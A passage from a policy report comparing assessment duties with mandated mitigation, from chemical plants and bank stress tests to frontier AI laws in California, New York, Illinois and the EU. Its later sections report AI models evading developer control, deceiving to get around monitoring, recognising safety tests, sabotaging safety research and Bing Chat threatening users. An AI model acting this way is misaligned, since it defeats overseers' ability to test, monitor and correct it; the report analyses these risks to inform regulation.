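This is more encouraging than the masonry results, and the hazard is closer to this report's subject than routine pollution is. But New Jersey had no comparison group, so nobody knows what the plants would have done without the rule. A spokesman for the American Chemistry Council, an industry body, said in Claims Journal's *N.J. Mandates Safety Reviews for Facilities with Hazardous Chemicals* (2008) that the reviews documented "considerations you're already making". If he was right, the plants would have adopted many of the 143 measures anyway. He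 had an interest in calling the reviews unnecessary, and the officials who counted the measures had an interest in showing that their programme worked.

Companies also had reason to expect stricter rules. Governor Jon Corzine had pledged to require safer technology, according to PEER, an environmental group that criticised the 2008 rule for making action voluntary. In November 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have let the federal government order some high-risk plants to adopt safer technology, but it never became law. A company that expected such an order could have chosen a few cheap measures in the hope of avoiding an expensive one.

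A count of measures is also a poor guide to the reduction in risk. A plant that stops using a poisonous gas and a plant that slightly lowers the limit on one storage tank have each adopted one measure. Some measures move the risk elsewhere. If a plant stores less of a chemical, for example, it may need more frequent deliveries by road, which exposes people along the route. To judge the New Jersey rule properly, one would need to know how much each measure reduced the harm that the worst plausible accident would cause inside and outside the plant.

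### Does compulsory study improve the models?

Even if an organisation does nothing to reduce a hazard, studying it could be useful if the study improved the models enough to support a better rule later. Bank regulators have tried this with climate change, using exploratory stress tests. In an ordinary stress test, a large bank calculates what it would lose in an imagined recession, and a bad result can force it to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. In an exploratory test, the regulator doesn't base capital requirements on the result, so banks have less reason to hide their weaknesses.

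The Bank of England launched such a test for the largest UK banks and insurers in June 2021. It gave them three 30-year scenarios: governments cut emissions early, governments act late and abruptly, or governments do nothing more and the climate becomes much hotter. In the results, published in May 2022, climate risks reduced the companies' annual profits by an average of around 10% to 15%. The estimates varied widely between companies, partly because their methods differed. Many lacked data on their customers' emissions and plans to reduce them, or on the locations of corporate customers' buildings and factories. They often filled these gaps with models bought from similar outside suppliers, and did not always understand the models' assumptions well.

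The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ran a smaller pilot with the country's six largest banks in 2023. In one part, each bank estimated how its property loans would be affected by a severe hurricane in the north-eastern United States and by a disaster of its choice in another region. In the other part, the banks compared the effects of ten years of existing climate policies with those of a path to net-zero emissions by 2050. In its May 2024 summary, the Federal Reserve reported gaps in the banks' data on building characteristics, insurance cover and their customers' plans for managing climate risk. A bank that doesn't know whether a borrower has insurance can't tell who would pay for hurricane damage.

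Both exercises were good at revealing ignorance, but it is harder to show that they reduced it. The Bank of England found that companies had made progress but still had much to do. In December 2025 its supervisory arm replaced its 2019 expectations on climate risk with more detailed ones, covering scenario analysis and data, and gave companies six months to review their own shortcomings. The test may have informed these changes, but the Bank was already pressing companies on the subject before the test began. The Bank did not introduce a capital requirement specifically for climate risk as a result of the test.

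The American exercise did not lead to tighter expectations. In October 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued principles for how large banks should manage climate risk, but they withdrew them in October 2025. By then the Federal Reserve had also left an international network of central banks that develops climate scenarios. The pilot had found much the same gaps as the British test, so the findings can't explain why Britain tightened its expectations and the United States abandoned them. A change of government is a more likely explanation. Regulators can use an exploratory exercise to decide what to require next, but they don't have to act on its findings.

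Regulators chose the banks, so volunteers with unusually good models didn't distort the sample. The results still depended on each bank's own calculations, and a bank that expected a later capital requirement would have had some reason to report low losses. There was also no comparison group of large banks outside the tests. Repeating the exercise could at least have shown whether the gaps had narrowed, but neither regulator had done so by the end of 2025.

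Other compulsory studies have been poor even where the law also required action. Meat and poultry plants in the United States must analyse how their food could become contaminated and control the most important hazards. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, as Coglianese and Lazer report. The hazard analysis was incomplete at 42. The department had inspectors at every plant it regulated, but they lacked the expertise to judge a plant's plan and could only check whether the plant followed it.

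This was a small sample, and the wider programme may still have helped, since the department found about 10% to 60% less *Salmonella*, depending on the meat product, after it began. But the inspections give reason to doubt that compulsory studies reliably build knowledge. If nobody qualified reads a study, its author has little reason to do it well, and an unreliable study may be worse than none if it convinces people that they understand the hazard.

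Engineers learned a good deal about masonry buildings because cities made owners act. Paxton and colleagues write that mandatory programmes led to much of the development of strengthening techniques in California. Early projects had to use codes written for new buildings, but those codes were poorly suited to brick walls and flexible wooden floors. In the early 1980s, a large series of tests led to methods designed for brick buildings, which aimed to minimise the work each one needed. In Los Angeles, the 1994 Northridge earthquake moderately or severely damaged about 200 of more than 5,800 strengthened buildings, or about 3%, which was better than a panel of experts had expected.

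The earthquake gave engineers information that they could not have got from assessing unstrengthened buildings alone. It did not prove that the strengthened buildings would survive a worse earthquake, because the shaking in most of Los Angeles was not especially severe. The usual argument for stopping at assessment is that organisations should learn before they act, but they may have to try a fix to find out whether it works. A regulator could start with a limited number of sites to limit the consequences of mistakes.

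### Why routine pollution is a poor guide to catastrophe

A factory that wastes less solvent also buys less. If a change costs $100,000 and saves $40,000 a year, it pays for itself in two and a half years, so the managers have a good reason to make it even if they care nothing about pollution. They may not have known about it until the law made them look. A duty to study works well in this situation because it gives managers the information they lacked.

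An owner who accepts an accurate study may still, however, have no financial reason to strengthen a building. In the 1980s, officials expected California's masonry law to lead to about $4 billion of work, or roughly $154,000 for each of the 25,900 buildings. Suppose, using invented figures, that strengthening a building would spare its owner $500,000 of damage in a severe earthquake, and that the yearly chance of such an earthquake is 1%. The expected saving is $5,000 a year, so the owner would need about 31 years to recover the cost, even without interest. Strengthening would also protect other people, but that saves the owner little or nothing.

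The danger of these buildings was also well known. Engineers had seen them collapse in many earthquakes, yet owners left most of them alone unless a city required action. A company with a low-confidence hazard can also excuse inaction by questioning the model, so voluntary action should be even less common if the company bears a similarly small share of the loss. Nuclear plant owners did make voluntary changes after the examinations, but their regulator could have ordered those changes, and a severe accident would have destroyed their own expensive reactor.

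Routine pollution also provides feedback that rare disasters do not. A factory can measure its releases this year, change a process and see next year whether the change worked. Researchers can compare thousands of factories over several years, as Bennear did. Suppose a law makes 100 chemical plants study their hazards, and this halves each plant's yearly chance of a catastrophic accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The chance of a decade with no accident at any of the plants would be about 37% without the law and about 61% with it. A decade without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the law had worked, and a single disaster would be weak evidence that it had failed.

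Damage claims in the US chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. Two federal agencies introduced rules during that period, in 1992 and 1996, that made companies analyse accident hazards and manage them. Coglianese and Lazer cite the fall as a positive sign, but warn that such figures don't control for other causes. The period began five years before the first rule. The figures can also mislead because the claims come largely from fairly common accidents, and a company can become much better at preventing small fires without reducing its chance of a catastrophic release.

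Because the outcome is hard to observe, regulators tend to count the measures companies adopt. This is reasonable if they also record what each measure would do in a severe accident and which measures the company declined. Otherwise, a company can improve its score every year with small changes without making the expensive one that would prevent the disaster.

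## How do frontier AI laws divide assessment from mitigation?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to write their own rules for handling catastrophic risk and to follow them. None of these states sets a maximum level of risk. The European Union's AI Act does require developers to mitigate serious risks, but it leaves them to propose what level is acceptable. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, under which a court could have decided that a model was too dangerous to release.

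### The bill that California's governor vetoed

The vetoed bill was SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It mainly covered models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

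Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. It would then have had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model or using it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

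These duties required developers to act but set no numerical pass mark. NERC's heatwave standard specifies which simulated failures a grid planner must fix, but SB 1047 did not define how likely a catastrophe had to be before the risk became unreasonable. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risk. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could have lost in court even if it had followed its own protocol exactly.

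One advantage of this approach for a low-confidence hazard is that a judge can decide whether a developer was careful even if nobody can calculate the risk. It also stops a developer from protecting itself with a weak protocol. But developers would not have known exactly what the law required until someone sued, and the comparison with similar companies would have been a poor guide if the whole industry had neglected the same danger.

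The bill also addressed the possibility that a developer's safety argument was wrong. It would have required a senior officer to sign an annual statement assessing the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm. Ord and colleagues' formula for a flawed argument depends on an estimate of this kind, which experts rarely provide.

An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later ones up to 30%. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order the developer to stop.

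Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

### Which catastrophes SB 53 covers

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, was above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller developer with an equally powerful model must publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, but doesn't need a safety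 framework and isn't subject to the law's civil penalties.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
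- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Each part of the definition leaves something out. If a criminal uses a model's instructions to attack a power grid and directs the attack throughout, the attack appears to fall outside all three categories. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but they probably wouldn't count as a single incident.

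The word "foreseeable" could be hard to apply to hazards that models capture poorly. A developer that can't explain well how a model might escape its control could argue that the risk is speculative and therefore not foreseeable. That argument would be difficult to make about loss of control in general, because the legislature named it in the law's findings alongside hacking and biological attacks. It would be easier to make about a particular way of losing control that nobody has yet demonstrated.

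### A standard that the developer writes

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities;
- the mitigations it applies when a model reaches them;
- how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
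- its use of outside assessors;
- its protection of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, against theft.

SB 53 doesn't set a threshold, name a test or list a safeguard. The duty to assess a model also depends on the developer's framework, because the developer has to summarise whatever assessments that framework calls for. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a developer probably couldn't reject mitigation altogether, though it might be able to promise very little.

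Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both test whether their models help novices with ten tasks involved in making a biological weapon. In its framework, Alder promises not to release a model that helps with three or more tasks until a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. Birch promises in its framework to "consider further safeguards" for a model with the same score. Both models help with four tasks. Alder releases its model with a filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests. Birch holds a meeting, writes down its options and releases its model with no filter.

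Alder has broken the law because it set itself a mandated-action tier and then failed to meet it. Birch probably hasn't, because the tier it wrote requires only assessment, which leaves it in much the same position as a grid planner under R10. SB 53 makes developers carry out measures they chose themselves, so how much mitigation it compels depends on what each developer has promised. It is therefore neither an assessment-only rule nor a mitigation mandate.

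This gives developers a reason to promise less or to write vaguely. SB 1047 would have limited the vagueness by requiring protocols to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has no such requirement.

But the law has some advantages over voluntary promises. According to its findings, the major developers had already published frameworks, so the law turned existing commitments into legal duties. Publication also lets customers and critics compare Alder's promise with Birch's. In Palo Alto, public engineering reports seem to have put useful pressure on building owners.

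A developer can still weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the developer can release a model before publishing its justification. A poor justification doesn't violate the law unless it is dishonest. Alder could apparently lower its promise from 99% to 90% on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its justification later in the month.

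### What developers must report

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It doesn't have to explain why it declined a particular safeguard. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where it safely can.

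Some risks arise before release, because developers use new models in their own work. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The office must review reports of serious incidents, but the law doesn't expressly require it to review these summaries and gives it no power to order a safeguard. By contrast, the NRC had to decide whether to order changes after nuclear plants sent in their flood studies.

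#### False statements and incidents

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Alder would break this rule if its model helped with four tasks and it reported only two. The ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If Birch honestly reported a pass on a test that missed the danger, it probably wouldn't violate the ban, provided that it was reasonable to rely on the test. The ban therefore does little to correct poor models of a hazard, but it gives developers a reason to disclose weaknesses they know about.

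The rules on incidents may also miss useful evidence. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. The developer may therefore not have to report an informative near miss, such as a model that escapes its control and is caught before anyone gets hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring even if no one is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

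#### Penalties

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. If delaying a release cost Alder $5 million a week, the maximum penalty for one violation would equal the cost of about a day and a half of delay. The total could be higher if a court found many violations, but the law doesn't explain how to count them. Damage to its reputation may deter the company more than the fine.

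SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the attorney general, even if the company has obeyed its framework. This is a valuable check on a weak framework, because an insider may know that the promised safeguards don't work. But SB 53 doesn't let the attorney general stop a release because of such a report. The attorney general can pass the report to the governor or the legislature, which could change the law.

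### New York removes its ban

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it in June 2025, prohibited a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed this ban first among the important differences from California's bill.

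Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of a phrase like "unreasonable risk", but lawmakers could have defined the phrase. Instead, the amending bill, printed by the New York State Senate (2026), repealed the original article, including the ban, and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. Hochul signed the bill in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

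The final act still prohibits large developers from operating a frontier model in New York, but only when they have not filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers details such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and failure to file it can cost $1,000 a day. A developer that files on time and follows a weak framework may release a model that the original act would have banned.

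The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But the final version also dropped language that would have limited liability to harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

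New York's information requirements are somewhat stricter than California's. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, will administer the act. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. These powers could gradually make frameworks easier to compare, but the act gives the office no express power to set an acceptable level of risk.

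### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and the ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover. From 1 January 2028, it also requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference from the other two states' laws, neither of which requires an audit.

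The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without copying them. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

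An Illinois auditor would probably flag Alder's 95% filter, because Alder promised 99%, but would have no clear ground for failing Birch, which kept its promise to consider further safeguards. The audit tests compliance, and the auditor need not judge whether the framework is good enough. It is still a much better check than R10's, because NERC's auditors need only confirm that an evaluation exists.

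The law requires developers to file disclosure statements from January 2027, but it requires frameworks and audits only from 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* suggests that the delay gives the field about a year and a half to build auditing expertise. That seems sensible, because American meat inspectors who lacked expertise could not judge plants' hazard plans. But the first audits will not show whether the frameworks worked before 2028.

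Members of the public can't sue to enforce these laws the way opponents of federal projects sue under NEPA. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In California, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, although employees can sue over retaliation.

All three states plan to review their rules, but California's review is narrower. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. New York's office can recommend any change to its state's act in annual reports from 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency can do the same from 2029. The New York and Illinois reviews could lead to a mitigation mandate if the evidence supported one, but no finding would trigger it automatically.

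### Europe requires mitigation

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, "assess and mitigate" possible systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act therefore requires mitigation whatever the developer has promised.

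The act doesn't define how much mitigation is enough. The details are in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can choose whether to sign it, and those that don't must show that they comply in another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer works through these steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks from its model. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and harmful manipulation, and it must also look for others.
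2. It analyses each risk, using model evaluations and other evidence.
3. It compares the results with criteria that it has defined and justified in advance, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. If the risk is acceptable, it may proceed. If not, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risk again.

For low-confidence hazards, the third step requires the developer to add a safety margin that allows for limits and uncertainties in its assessment and mitigations. Suppose Birch decides that helping with up to four weapons tasks is acceptable, but its test may miss as many as two. It should then treat a measured score above two as unacceptable. A less reliable test would require a larger margin, so Birch would have a reason to improve it.

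The fourth step addresses FERC's objection to the solar storm standard, since a developer that finds an unacceptable risk can't simply carry on. But the developer still proposes the criteria, and it has a reason to find the risks acceptable if it wants to release the model. To counter this, the Code generally requires independent outside evaluators, and it requires developers to give their framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require the developer to mitigate a risk or withdraw the model from the market.

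The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the act gave the Commission power from August 2026 to fine developers who breach them. A fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | Who must assess | Who sets the acceptable level | Is action compulsory? | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100m | A court, by deciding what is "unreasonable" | Yes | Annual auditor and attorney general | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat |
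| California SB 53 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500m revenue | The developer | Only as its framework promises | Attorney general | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as SB 53 | The developer | Only as its framework promises | State office and attorney general | $1m, then $3m |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework from 2028) | Same as SB 53 | The developer | Only as its framework promises | Annual auditor, state agency and attorney general | $1m, then $3m |
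| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The developer, subject to challenge by the Commission | Yes | AI Office and, usually, outside evaluators | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

### The first frameworks and an early dispute

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025. It covers cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapon named in the law, and sabotage or loss of control by AI systems. It sorts models into tiers by capability and describes the company's mitigations, its protection of model weights and its response to incidents. Anthropic kept this document separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. The separation is lawful, but readers have to check which of a company's promises the state can enforce. The ban on false statements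 still applies to a company's claims about its voluntary policy if they concern catastrophic risk.

A dispute soon showed that compliance can depend on a framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cyber capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself behaving deceptively or sabotaging work. OpenAI denied any violation, saying those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

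The accusation doesn't establish a violation. To prove one, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the group's reading of OpenAI's sentence was correct. SB 53 has no rule for resolving such ambiguities, and a developer could benefit from unclear promises unless courts interpret them against the developer.

There will be little public evidence about compliance for some time. California's annual reports on critical safety incidents are due starting in January 2027 and will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. Outsiders can read developers' frameworks and their reports on released models, but not their summaries of risks from internal use.

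### Federal attempts to replace state law

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that when Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a model for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so the order's effect depends on the courts and Congress.

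The state laws already provide for federal rules. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York can also let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. In Illinois, a developer could satisfy the whole act by complying with a designated federal standard, but only if that standard also requires equivalent independent audits. A federal law that expressly pre-empted the states could remove the audit requirement without replacing it.

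*The Frontier Act*, a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, would define incidents more broadly than the states do. It counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control of the model, as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt, so it would cover many of the near misses that SB 53 leaves out.

In September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A company that ignored the accord would face no legal penalty under it, and signatories would still have to meet their duties under state law.

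## Is assessment without mandated mitigation suited to catastrophic AI risk?

A duty to assess offers weaker protection against frontier AI than against heatwaves or floods, because AI developers create the hazard they assess, their models can sometimes detect a safety test, and other people would suffer most of the losses. But for some AI hazards, nobody has shown that there is an effective measure for a regulator to require. The case for requiring mitigation therefore depends on the hazard, and it is stronger for cheap measures than for expensive ones.

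### How much evidence should a rule need?

Some researchers and politicians want strong evidence before lawmakers restrict AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) disagree, but they quote this group's main claims in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard". They asked for research on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with older tools. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, withholding it prevents little harm. They also wanted a blueprint matching policies to the conditions society might face, so that lawmakers would know in advance how to respond to different evidence.

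In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. They conclude that policymakers should not commit themselves based on speculative numbers. Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

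These are mainly arguments against heavy commitments, so they leave room for an assessment-only tier. Bommasani's group also called for developers to register and test models and report incidents, though it didn't say what regulators should do in response. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after his veto. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can calculate a reliable probability, but a regulator may only need to know whether the probability is above a threshold, which can be very low when the measure is cheap and the potential loss is huge.

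Waiting for better evidence also carries risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains why time alone may not resolve the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. Developers have reasons to keep important information private, and a model's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world (the "evaluation gap"). Researchers also have solid data on only some risks, including cybersecurity, and rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies for risks from future capabilities.

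Casper and his co-authors conclude that lawmakers should regulate now to get evidence that is missing from the public record. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's new chatbot, Bing Chat, threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that caused it, so outside researchers could not learn from it. Policymakers who rely only on published evidence will also tend to neglect harms that are hard to measure or have never happened.

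Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is about process. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 goals, including model registration, internal and independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Almost all of the list belongs in the assessment-only tier, because a developer could meet all the documentation duties without reducing any risk.

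Proponents expect risk assessment duties to change conduct. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If the law made developers document dangers and let courts compare their records with those of their peers, a developer would have a reason to fix the dangers it had recorded. This is plausible, but fear of lawsuits could also lead a developer to write as little as the law allows. Many of the hazard analyses required of American meat plants were incomplete.

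Casper and colleagues describe the downside of process rules, such as registration, as practically negligible. This is probably right for registration, but a full risk assessment costs more, and federal agencies' experience under NEPA suggests that some of it would be written for lawyers rather than for the reader. The benefit also depends on someone acting on the results. When critics warn that the 15 duties would lead to stricter rules later, Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. That would give a developer that opposes stricter rules a reason to make its evidence unpersuasive.

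A study of public comments offers some support for the view that voluntary channels won't supply enough evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from businesses introduced less evidence than comments of equal length from universities, governments and civil society groups. The study found little sign that companies were using comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical material. But it counted citations and references, so it would have missed a company's unpublished test results unless the company cited them.

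A third group thinks that disclosure and assessment are too weak even if they produce good evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, opposes using SB 53 as a model for federal law. It objects that the law has no system for verifying compliance, no minimum standard for developers' promises, too little flexibility and no emergency powers. It points out that a developer could identify a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use and have no duty under the law to reduce it. FERC made the same objection to NERC's rule on local solar-storm peaks. SB 53 does, however, require developers to carry out any mitigation their own frameworks promise. ARI also quotes Newsom's verdict that the law he signed "does a little, not enough".

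On 16 September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026), asking that the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards and that independent audits be mandatory. One proposal in AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* would make companies' progress conditional on a strong safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. AI Futures concedes that risk assessment is subjective, and that this makes the scheme vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. When the risk model is weak, the person who judges the safety case has more discretion, whether that person works for the company or the state.

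### When the developer creates the hazard

A grid planner can't prevent a heatwave, but an AI developer decides whether to train and release a model. Even without a technical fix, the developer can always delay the release or restrict access. In this respect, an unreleased model is more like a new nuclear plant than an existing one protected by the backfit rule, which is a good reason to make the developer prove that the model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights for anyone to download, so it is easiest to act before release.

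Competition weakens this argument. If a rival will release an equally capable model next month, one company's delay protects the public for a month at most. That is a reason to apply the same rule to all developers, although a national law won't reach every foreign developer.

Relying on assessment alone is also harder to justify because much of the damage would fall on people other than the developer. In a hypothetical case, a four-week delay to improve a safeguard would cost a developer $400 million and avert an expected $1 billion of damage. If the developer would bear only a tenth of that damage, or $100 million, it has the same financial reason as Eastmere Power to decline the precaution. Lawsuits could raise its share, but a company can't pay more than it has, so liability becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible loss grows beyond the company's assets.

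### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas measuring a river doesn't change how it floods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests of whether models would sabotage safety research when placed in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. When asked, two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, could distinguish these tests from records of real use. When the testers used the same software to set ordinary tasks, the models did little better than chance at telling them from real use. Realistic software therefore makes tests harder to recognise, but the sabotage scenario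 can still give them away. Either model could have behaved better because it recognised a test, though the result doesn't show that this happened.

Passing a safety test is much less reassuring if a dangerous model can recognise the test even some of the time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would sabotage its developer's work. If a test catches 90% of such models and never fails a safe one, a pass lowers the chance to about 1.1%. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do, the test catches only 45% of them, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 5.8%.

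A mandated-action tier has this weakness too. If the law requires a fix only after a failed test, a developer has no duty to fix a model that passes by deception. Regulators can reduce the problem by requiring some measures regardless of test results, as the NRC did when it ordered portable pumps and generators for every nuclear plant. For AI, such measures could include isolating models during tests and protecting their weights from theft.

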